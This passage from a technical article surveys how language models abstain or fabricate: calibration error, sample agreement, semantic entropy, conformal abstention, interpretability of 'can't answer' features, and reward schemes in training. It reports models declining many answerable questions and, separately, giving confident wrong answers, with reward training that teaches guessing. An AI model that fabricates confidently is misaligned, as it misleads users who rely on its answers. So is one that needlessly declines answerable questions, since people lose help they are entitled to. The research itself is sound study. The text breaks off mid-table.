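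The same two leading models look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam. Scale AI, which publishes the test's results, calculates calibration error from each model's stated confidence. In its February 2026 figures, as reproduced in an online article about the test, the error was 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of this error, because a model looks overconfident when its right answer is marked wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

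*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found that a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, was about as confident on harder questions as on easier ones, though it was less accurate. On a chart-reading quiz, its average stated confidence was 97.9% and its accuracy was 97.1%. On harder questions about financial documents, its confidence was still about 98%, but its accuracy was only about 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated on the documents but underconfident on the quiz, with 89.3% confidence and the same 97.1% accuracy. The document test had only 41 questions, each asked three times, and Sánchez works for a company, Toryx.

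The confidence that small models state may be unusable for deciding when to abstain. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

### Agreement among repeated samples

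Another approach is to sample several answers and count how many match the most common one. If seven of ten samples agree, the confidence score is 70%.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared this score with stated confidence. They used three mid-sized open reasoning models and 17 tasks, mostly multiple choice. When they drew several samples, they averaged the confidence stated in those that gave the most common answer. They also tested the average of the two scores. The table gives AUROC:

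| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3% | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Agreement | 2 | 70.6% | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Agreement | 8 | 79.4% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Both combined | 2 | 84.2% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| Both combined | 8 | 88.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

With two samples, combining agreement and stated confidence worked better than using either signal alone with eight. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement by itself divides the questions into two groups. Stated confidence can then rank the answers within each group.

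How well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones also depends on the subject. On law questions, a single statement of confidence had an AUROC of 57.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and combining both signals over eight samples raised it only to 68.1%. A threshold that works well for mathematics could therefore be nearly useless in a legal product.

### Semantic entropy

Counting matches is easy when every answer is a letter or a number. When answers are sentences, a program also has to recognise that "He trained in Paris" and "Paris was where he studied" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

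Suppose someone asks where the minor painter studied. The system samples ten answers at temperature 1. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Say six answers mean Paris, three mean Vienna and one means Munich. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

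Here p is the share of answers in a group. In this example, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All mean Paris, in any wording | 0 |
| Six mean Paris, three Vienna, one Munich | 0.90 |
| Each names a different city | 2.30 |

The system abstains when the entropy is above a chosen limit. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "Paris" would have the maximum entropy of 2.30, and the system would abstain even though the model gave the same answer every time.

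This simpler version of semantic entropy needs only the text of the answers. The main version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and the two performed about equally well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0%. Entropy without grouping by meaning averaged 69.1%, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 69.8%.

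The method can put answers that agree into separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998, and others gave just 1998. The method grouped these separately and so flagged a correct answer as a likely fabrication.

Longer texts require another step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Semantic entropy again separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model directly.

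Most of these results come from models released in 2023, such as Llama 2. Newer reasoning models may benefit less, because they can consider and discard alternatives before answering. Del and colleagues tested one model with long and short reasoning and found that agreement among samples was a much weaker signal with long reasoning.

Semantic entropy, like any check that compares repeated answers, needs varied samples, so a system that only decodes greedily cannot use it. But a developer can show the user the greedy answer and draw extra samples only to score it. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, with ten extra samples at temperature 0.9. A developer can therefore combine deterministic decoding with an "I don't know" fallback, though in this setup the system has to generate eleven answers per question and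 compare them.

### Errors made with high certainty

Semantic entropy catches answers that vary from one sample to the next. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that missing knowledge cannot explain. They took questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy attempt and in five samples at temperature 0.5, then put new text before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Alice asks Bob the questions, and Bob is a weaker student who only needs to pass a test. With the new text added, some of the answers were wrong.

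For each of these errors, the researchers measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between the top two tokens, and by semantic entropy. They set the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of that threshold.

Those percentages exclude errors on questions the model could not answer in the first place, so they don't give the share of all hallucinations that are confident. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The Alice and Bob prompt is also weak evidence because it describes Bob as the weaker student, which makes a wrong answer a plausible continuation of the story. The child's request has no such feature, but it also produced confident errors.

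These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. For Mistral 7B on trivia questions, of the confident errors that appeared with at least one of the two prompts, 28% appeared with both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. Post-training made the problem worse, since about 20% of the base model's errors had a probability above 50%, while about 20% of the assistant version's errors had a probability above 90%.

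*HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by the model's certainty and by whether it has the correct knowledge. Confident errors may need different remedies depending on whether the model has that knowledge. Asking the question again in plain words could expose an error of the kind Simhi and colleagues found, because the model answers the plain version correctly. It would not help if the model had learned a minor painter's birth year from a mistaken source.

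A threshold strict enough to block either kind of error would also block the many right answers that have lower confidence than these errors.

### Choosing a threshold

To set a threshold, a developer collects questions with known answers, runs the system on them and ranks its answers by confidence. The invented example below uses ten questions. Each row shows what happens if the system gives that answer and every answer above it.

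| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | Wrong | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 95% | Right | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 91% | Right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 88% | Right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | Right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 72% | Wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 60% | Right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
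| 45% | Wrong | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 30% | Wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The third and fourth columns form a risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate among the answers changes as the system answers more questions. At a threshold of 80%, the system gives five right answers and one wrong one. It makes three justified abstentions and one over-abstention, on the answer with 60% confidence.

A threshold works poorly against wrong answers like the one at 97%. Blocking it requires a threshold above 97%, which leaves one answer out of ten and discards five right ones.

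Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 18 of them. The AUROC is therefore 75%, similar to many of the figures that Del and colleagues measured, so this signal is not unusually bad.

The best threshold, like the best instruction, depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses half a point, the best threshold is 60%, which gives six right answers and two wrong ones, for a total of 6 − 2 × 0.5 = 5 points. If a wrong answer loses three points, the best threshold is 80%, which gives five right answers and one wrong one, for a total of 5 − 3 = 2 points.

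In the first case, the formula from the theory section would set the threshold at 33%, so the model would also give the wrong answer that has 45% confidence. The model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 60%, so the developer does better to choose the threshold from the results.

The same tradeoff between coverage and errors appears in released models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions asked without documents, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower.

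### What conformal abstention guarantees

A threshold chosen from ten questions may largely reflect chance. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that accounts for this chance and limits how often the system is wrong on new questions.

The developer picks a limit α and takes n questions with known answers, called the calibration set. For any threshold, let e be the number of wrong answers that the system would still give on this set. The rule is to use the lowest threshold for which

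(e + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With the ten questions above and a limit of 20%, one wrong answer is acceptable because 2/11 is 18%, but two are not because 3/11 is 27%. The system can therefore give the top six answers. With a limit of 10%, one wrong answer is too many, so the system can give only the top answer. A larger calibration set makes the rule less strict. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 10%, it permits 99 wrong answers.

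The extra 1 in the numerator covers the possibility that the system answers the next question wrongly. If that question resembles the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the n + 1 questions. The system answers at most a share α of them wrongly, so the chance that it answers the next one wrongly is at most α. This bound holds even if the confidence score is uncalibrated or useless, though a useless score makes the system abstain more often.

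Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro on puzzles about when a person could have been somewhere, given where others saw them during the day. With a limit of 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, they compared two scores for the greedy answer:

| Score | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples that match the greedy answer | 6.5% | 11.2% |
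| Token probability of the greedy answer | 8.4% | 21.9% |

Both scores stayed within the limit, but token probability required about twice as many abstentions as the other. The two performed similarly on trivia questions with short answers.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If a system answers only 20% of questions, a limit of 10% allows half of its answers to be wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that hold with high probability for the calibration set a developer has.

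Users mostly care about the error rate among the answers they receive. The methods in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) are meant to control that rate.

Controlling it has a minimum cost, which *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits to Kotte. If a model would get a share μ of all questions wrong, and at most a share α of its answers may be wrong, it must decline at least

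(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. For a model that is wrong 40% of the time and a limit of 10%, this comes to 33%. That minimum assumes a perfect signal that blocks only wrong answers. In the ten-question example, meeting the same limit means declining 90% of the questions.

The guarantee also depends on correct grading. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of the puzzle answers by hand and found that grades based on a standard measure of word overlap were wrong for 45 of them. They graded with a language model instead, which was wrong on 4, and calculated that the true error rate could be up to about 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

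### When new questions differ from the calibration set

The proof assumes that new questions and calibration questions are exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. A random sample of last month's customer questions meets this condition if customers keep asking the same sorts of things. A public trivia set probably doesn't, because customers ask about other subjects.

Suppose a system with a given threshold wrongly answers 2% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of the calibration questions are easy, the overall rate of wrong answers is 7.6%, within a limit of 10%. If customers then ask 80% hard questions, the rate rises to 24.4%. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to this system. This is a realistic concern because Michael and colleagues found that models were most overconfident on hard questions.

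The guarantee can fail if a model's settings change after calibration, even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four multiple-choice datasets. For each question, the systems returned a set of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. The sets contained it 90.2% of the time on average when the models ran with the same settings during calibration and testing, but the guarantee no longer held when the settings differed.

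This can happen when a program reads token probabilities after applying the temperature. In the example of the painter's birth year, a threshold of 80% would block "1912" at temperature 1 (67%) but allow it at temperature 0.5 (87%). A developer who lowers the temperature after setting the threshold therefore has to recalibrate it.

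## What happens inside a model when it answers or declines

The confidence scores in the last section mostly come from a model's output. Researchers with access to the model itself can also examine the numbers it computes between reading a question and producing the first token of its reply. They can often use these numbers to distinguish questions the model can answer from questions it should decline, yet the model may answer both kinds.

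### A default tendency to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They followed how features strengthen or weaken one another in the copy, then tested their conclusions by altering the same features in the original model.

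When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and replies that it can find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produces this reply. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant help activate this group, so the model tends to decline by default. An unfamiliar name activates the group further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

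The tendency to decline seems to come from post-training. Without the conversation format, the same model continues the text, completing "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

Lindsey and colleagues also made the model fabricate an answer by activating the known-answer features during the Batkin question. It named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

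The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name weakly activated the features for familiar people and known answers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too. The model apparently answered because the name was familiar, even though it could not supply a correct title.

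These are selected cases from one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they had to alter the features far beyond their normal levels to change the replies. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, so the account is probably incomplete.

### Turning abstention up and down

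In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature responded to known subjects of all four kinds, and another responded to unknown ones, including a misspelt "Michael Joordan" and a non-existent film called *20 Angry Men*.

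The researchers then altered these features while testing Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown subjects, some of which it normally declined to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's influence from the parameters made the model decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline only slightly less often, but also made it invent facts about a non-existent player. The larger models showed the same pattern more weakly.

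Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before post-training had taught it to decline. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to the words "I don't know". The "unknown" feature also reduces attention to the name in later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it.

The alterations were very large, about twice the size of all the activity at that point in the network, so they may not reflect normal operation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a smaller intervention on a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. The researchers computed the difference between the model's activity on questions it answered with high confidence and on those it answered with low confidence, then added or subtracted that difference, scaled to at most 6% of the normal activity. Adding it made the model abstain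 less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

Changing a model's internal activity to make it abstain more can also make it decline questions it should answer, as prompting it to abstain can. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used pairs of questions that differ in one phrase, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about an invented novel. They averaged the difference in activity over 64 pairs and added it to Qwen3-4B's activity as it read new questions. When added at some layers, it made the model decline more of the questions it should decline, but also more of those it should answer. The results were nearly the same whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first.

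Itai and colleagues also computed a direction for refusing harmful requests, which partly overlapped with the one for missing knowledge. In one example, the unaltered model did not recognise a film character called Susie Trenton. After the researchers subtracted the harmful-request direction, it named an invented actress who supposedly played her. Weakening a model's refusals in this way may therefore also lead it to fabricate more.

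### The commit-abstain margin

Familiarity with a name doesn't explain every case, because many unanswerable questions involve no unfamiliar name. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the choice between answering and abstaining more directly, using the scores of the possible first tokens. They define the commit-abstain margin as

margin = z_answer − z_abstain

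Here z_abstain is the highest score among 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know", and z_answer is the highest score among all other tokens. A positive margin favours answering over abstaining.

The margin is the logit of the model's best answering token minus that of its best abstaining token. Greedy decoding starts with an answering token if the margin is positive and an abstaining token if it is negative. Changing the temperature does not change the margin's sign. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its best answering token was about 26 times as probable as its best abstaining token at temperature 1.

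Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Half the questions were unanswerable because they had no known answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or required several documents, one of which the dataset's creators had removed.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. On average, an answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one 81% of the time, a measure called AUROC. The lowest AUROC for any model and dataset was 64%, so every model contained some information about which questions it should decline.

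Even so, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin. All the models used greedy decoding, so these failures occurred without random sampling.

The opposite error was about as common, with the models leaning towards abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions. Qwen 3.5 9B leaned towards answering the fewest unanswerable questions (11%), but it leaned towards abstaining on 45% of the answerable ones. Some of those abstentions may have prevented wrong answers, but the researchers did not check whether the model would have answered correctly.

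### Early components and late ones

Nguyen and colleagues examined the parts of the network to find out where the margin comes from. A model of this kind has dozens of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each token. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the token scores from the final total. The margin is therefore approximately a sum of contributions. If the early components contribute +5 and the late ones −3, the margin is +2 and the model answers.

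The researchers selected about 80 promising components in each model and gave each one a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on) that multiplies its output. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the adjustment twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. Components mattered little if their gates opened under the first pressure and closed under the second. The researchers classed a component as promoting answers if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open.

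Nguyen and colleagues call these two classes of components the commit-abstain circuit, which typically makes up about 5% of a model's components. Those that promote answers tend to be in earlier layers. Even on unanswerable questions that the model declined, the running total favoured an answer through the first 80% of the layers, then turned sharply towards abstention. When the model answered wrongly, this late shift was too small. The researchers conclude that the model has signals for abstaining, but answers because they arrive late and are often too weak.

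To test this, they amplified the abstention components up to threefold. This reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. (The starting figures differ slightly from those above because they cover only the half of the questions set aside for testing.) Even amplifying the abstention components a thousandfold did not eliminate the wrong answers, whereas amplifying the answer components a hundredfold removed nearly all the needless abstentions.

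Removing components gave a less tidy result:

| Components removed | Switched from abstaining to answering | Switched from answering to abstaining | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those classed as promoting abstention | 17.1% | 7.8% | −3 points |
| Those classed as promoting answers | 31.7% | 3.4% | −17 points |

Removing the second group made the models answer far more often and become worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If the group only promoted answers, removing it should have made the models abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and conclude that these components maintain the distinction between the two kinds of question.

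The labels are probably part of the problem. The gates respond to the difference between a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, not to whether it favours answering or abstaining. In an example from the appendix, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The method classes it as promoting abstention, even though it favours answering in both cases. By the same rule, a component that lowers the margin only on unanswerable questions, as an abstention signal would be expected to, would count as promoting answers. The late turn in the running total does not depend on these labels, so it is better evidence for the timing than the positions of the two groups are.

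### A classifier that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to decide whether a model should answer. Its inputs are the contributions of the 16 to 64 components in the circuit, along with summary figures such as their average. It runs before the model produces any text and replaces the simple rule of abstaining when the margin is negative. These are the averages on the test questions:

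| Rule for abstaining | Right decisions | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative margin | 69.2% | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Classifier | 81.4% | 12.7% | about 25% |

(The last figure follows from the other two in its row, because half the questions were unanswerable.)

The classifier raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5, so most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions. The classifier prevented only about one in six of the answers to unanswerable questions.

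Part of the gain may come from a better threshold. On the multi-document questions, Llama 3.1 8B's margin had an AUROC of 87.5%, but it was negative for 74% of the answerable questions. Abstaining only when the margin fell below some negative value would have recovered many of those answers without a classifier. But a better threshold can't explain the whole gain, because the classifier raised average AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, from 78% to 86%. The choice of components also mattered, since a similar network with inputs from randomly chosen components outside the circuit was right no more often than the margin rule.

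Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers, had an average AUROC of only 53% in this test. This task differs from the one it was designed for, since when a model declines a question every time, its answers don't disagree.

The classifier also made more correct decisions than the margin rule on two datasets it had not seen in training. This was true for all ten models and for two larger ones, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, for which the researchers located the circuit and trained the classifier again. The average gain was 4.6 points on HotpotQA, where the supplied passages can be misleading, and 9.1 points on SelfAware, which includes questions with no definite answer. Developers need access to the model's internal activity to use this method, so customers of a commercial service usually can't build such a classifier themselves.

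It is uncertain how well these findings apply to the leading commercial models, which are much larger. The margin also describes only the moment before the first token. Its sign matched the full reply 97.6% of the time, and most exceptions were replies that began as answers but ended by declining. But if a model reasons at length before replying, its first token begins the reasoning and may indicate little about the eventual reply.

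The datasets also label every question as answerable or unanswerable, but real questions are often harder to classify. A question about a minor painter's birth year has a correct answer, so it would count as answerable in a dataset even if the model had never learned the year. Nguyen and colleagues do not study wrong answers to such questions.

### Familiar subjects, wrong facts

Wrong answers about familiar subjects are much harder to detect from a model's internal states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two open models complete 12,293 factual statements with greedy decoding. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", for example, because "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in its training text.

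For each error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model predicts the answer. If this changed the prediction as much as it typically did for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. Otherwise, they treated the error as a guess with little connection to the name. For Llama 3 8B, 16% of the errors were associated with the subject.

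They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to separate correct answers from each kind of error by the model's internal activity. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3 8B, with token probability for comparison:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the subject's name | 65% | 91% |
| Attention to the subject's name | 58% | 92% |
| Activity at the last token | 69% | 93% |
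| Probability of the answer | 49% | 86% |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. This fits the Karpathy case and suggests that a fallback based on such signals will work best for obscure subjects. Associated errors made up 1% of the completions about the least popular subjects and 14% of those about the most popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

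### Whether to answer, and whether the answer is right

Even when a model has information about whether its answer is right, that information may have little influence on whether it abstains. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer two sets of multiple-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer. In a later step, each model chose whether to show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The models did not write out their reasoning.

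All four models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but by only 3 to 22 percentage points. Their stated confidence usually predicted whether they would abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, internal activity just after the answer already indicated whether the model would abstain, before any mention of abstaining. The pattern that indicated this choice was almost unrelated to the one that indicated a right answer.

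Calibrated token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 62% to 80% compared with 51% to 68%. A separate check based on these probabilities can therefore catch some errors that the model would otherwise show the user.

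## Training models to abstain

Training changes a model's parameters, so it could strengthen the weak link between the model's internal signs of uncertainty and its behavior, but it can also weaken that link further. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, a standard way to improve reasoning, makes models say "I don't know" less often.

### Training on what the model already knows

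*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) addresses a problem with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the right answer to every training question. Some of those answers were never in the model's parameters, so the training teaches it to give a specific answer whether or not it has one.

The method has the model answer each training question once, and a program sorts the questions by whether the model's answer matches the key. In the main version, every training example keeps its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right or "I am unsure" if it got it wrong. In another version, a phrase such as "It is not known" replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong, so the trained model declines to answer.

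Zhang and colleagues tested the second version on short factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. For LLaMA-13B, a model from 2023, their published rates work out as follows for every 100 questions:

| Questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subjects as in training | Ordinary | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| | With "I don't know" | 38 | 6 | 56 |
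| New subjects | Ordinary | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| | With "I don't know" | 23 | 7 | 70 |

On the subjects used in training, the method removed about as many right answers as wrong ones, so it was worthwhile there only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The trade-off was much better on new subjects, where the method removed 51 wrong answers and 19 right ones.

Much of the loss on the training subjects seems to come from out-of-date labels. The labels recorded what the model could answer before training, and training would have enabled it to answer more. Of the 56 declined questions, the model would have got only about 7 right before any fine-tuning, but it got at least 22 right after ordinary fine-tuning.

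*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, a 2024 analysis of this kind of training, gives another cause of over-abstention. A model may correctly give one minor painter's birth year but not another's, so training teaches it to answer the first question with a date and the second with "I don't know". Because the model represents the two questions similarly, the conflicting labels can make it decline both.

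### Why rewarding right answers teaches guessing

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares each score with the group's average.

Suppose a model gives eight answers, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.25. The right answers score above the average, so training makes them more probable. The wrong answers and the abstentions are equally far below it, so training makes both less probable.

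Under this reward, "I don't know" never scores above average. If none of the eight answers is right, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same argument about this reward as Kalai and colleagues make about tests.

The habit of always answering can spread beyond the training subject. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a position paper, discusses Yin's finding that training on school mathematics made a model fabricate more when it lacked a software tool it needed. The paper's explanation is that the reward taught the model always to produce an answer.

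### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and tested them on questions with no answer. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

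All four models abstained less after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make these by altering real problems. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1 and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The altered version omits "beginning with 1", so the erased number could be 7 (if the list ran from 1 to 69) or 37 (if it ran from 27 to 44). A model with standard training treated the list as having 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained on the mixture answered "I don't know".

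The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after training:

| Model | Word problems, standard training | Word problems, 10% mixture | Factual questions, standard training | Factual questions, 10% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

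The smallest model needed a 30% mixture before it declined most unanswerable questions. A 10% mixture usually reduced accuracy only slightly. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition, and did not change on a third test. The loss was larger at 50%, where Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems dropped from 36% to 25%.

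Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, partly because training on mathematics carried over to factual questions. The test doesn't establish this, because a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored 100%. The factual questions came from SelfAware, which has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones, and the experiment used only the unanswerable ones.

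A wrong answer and "I don't know" also earn the same reward whenever a problem has a solution. This reward can teach a model to notice missing information, but it gives no incentive to decline a solvable problem that is too hard for the model.

### Scoring abstention above a wrong answer

A reward with three outcomes does give such a reason. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training then makes abstention more probable when wrong answers in a group outnumber right ones, because the group's average reward is below 0. In the group of eight answers above, the average becomes −0.25, so "I don't know" becomes more probable. If five of the eight were right, one wrong and two "I don't know", the average would be 0.5 and "I don't know" would become less probable.

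They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-outcome reward that gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
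| No | Two outcomes | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Three outcomes | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None, prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Two outcomes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three outcomes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model was given documents, training with the three-outcome reward cut wrong answers by about two thirds and raised accuracy compared with the untrained model. On CRAG alone, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

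The two-outcome reward produced still more right answers. With documents, switching to the three-outcome reward, which permits abstaining, lost about 8 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 29 wrong ones. The switch is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Few of the prompts in the earlier experiments avoided as many wrong answers for each right answer lost.

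The method also worked on a much larger model, though the effect was smaller. For Llama 3.3 70B, wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, and right answers stayed at about 51%. On the same tests, GPT-5 gave more right answers (65%) but also more wrong ones (28%) than Llama did with the method.

### Where the reward puts the threshold

If a model earns 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, answering with confidence p earns 2p − 1 points on average. This beats abstaining only if p is above (1 + r)/2, so changing r should move the threshold. *TIAR* (2026) points out that setting r to zero fixes it at 50%.

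Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied r while training two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. They used MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams with four options each, and added "I Don't Know" as a fifth. The cells give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite | Qwen |
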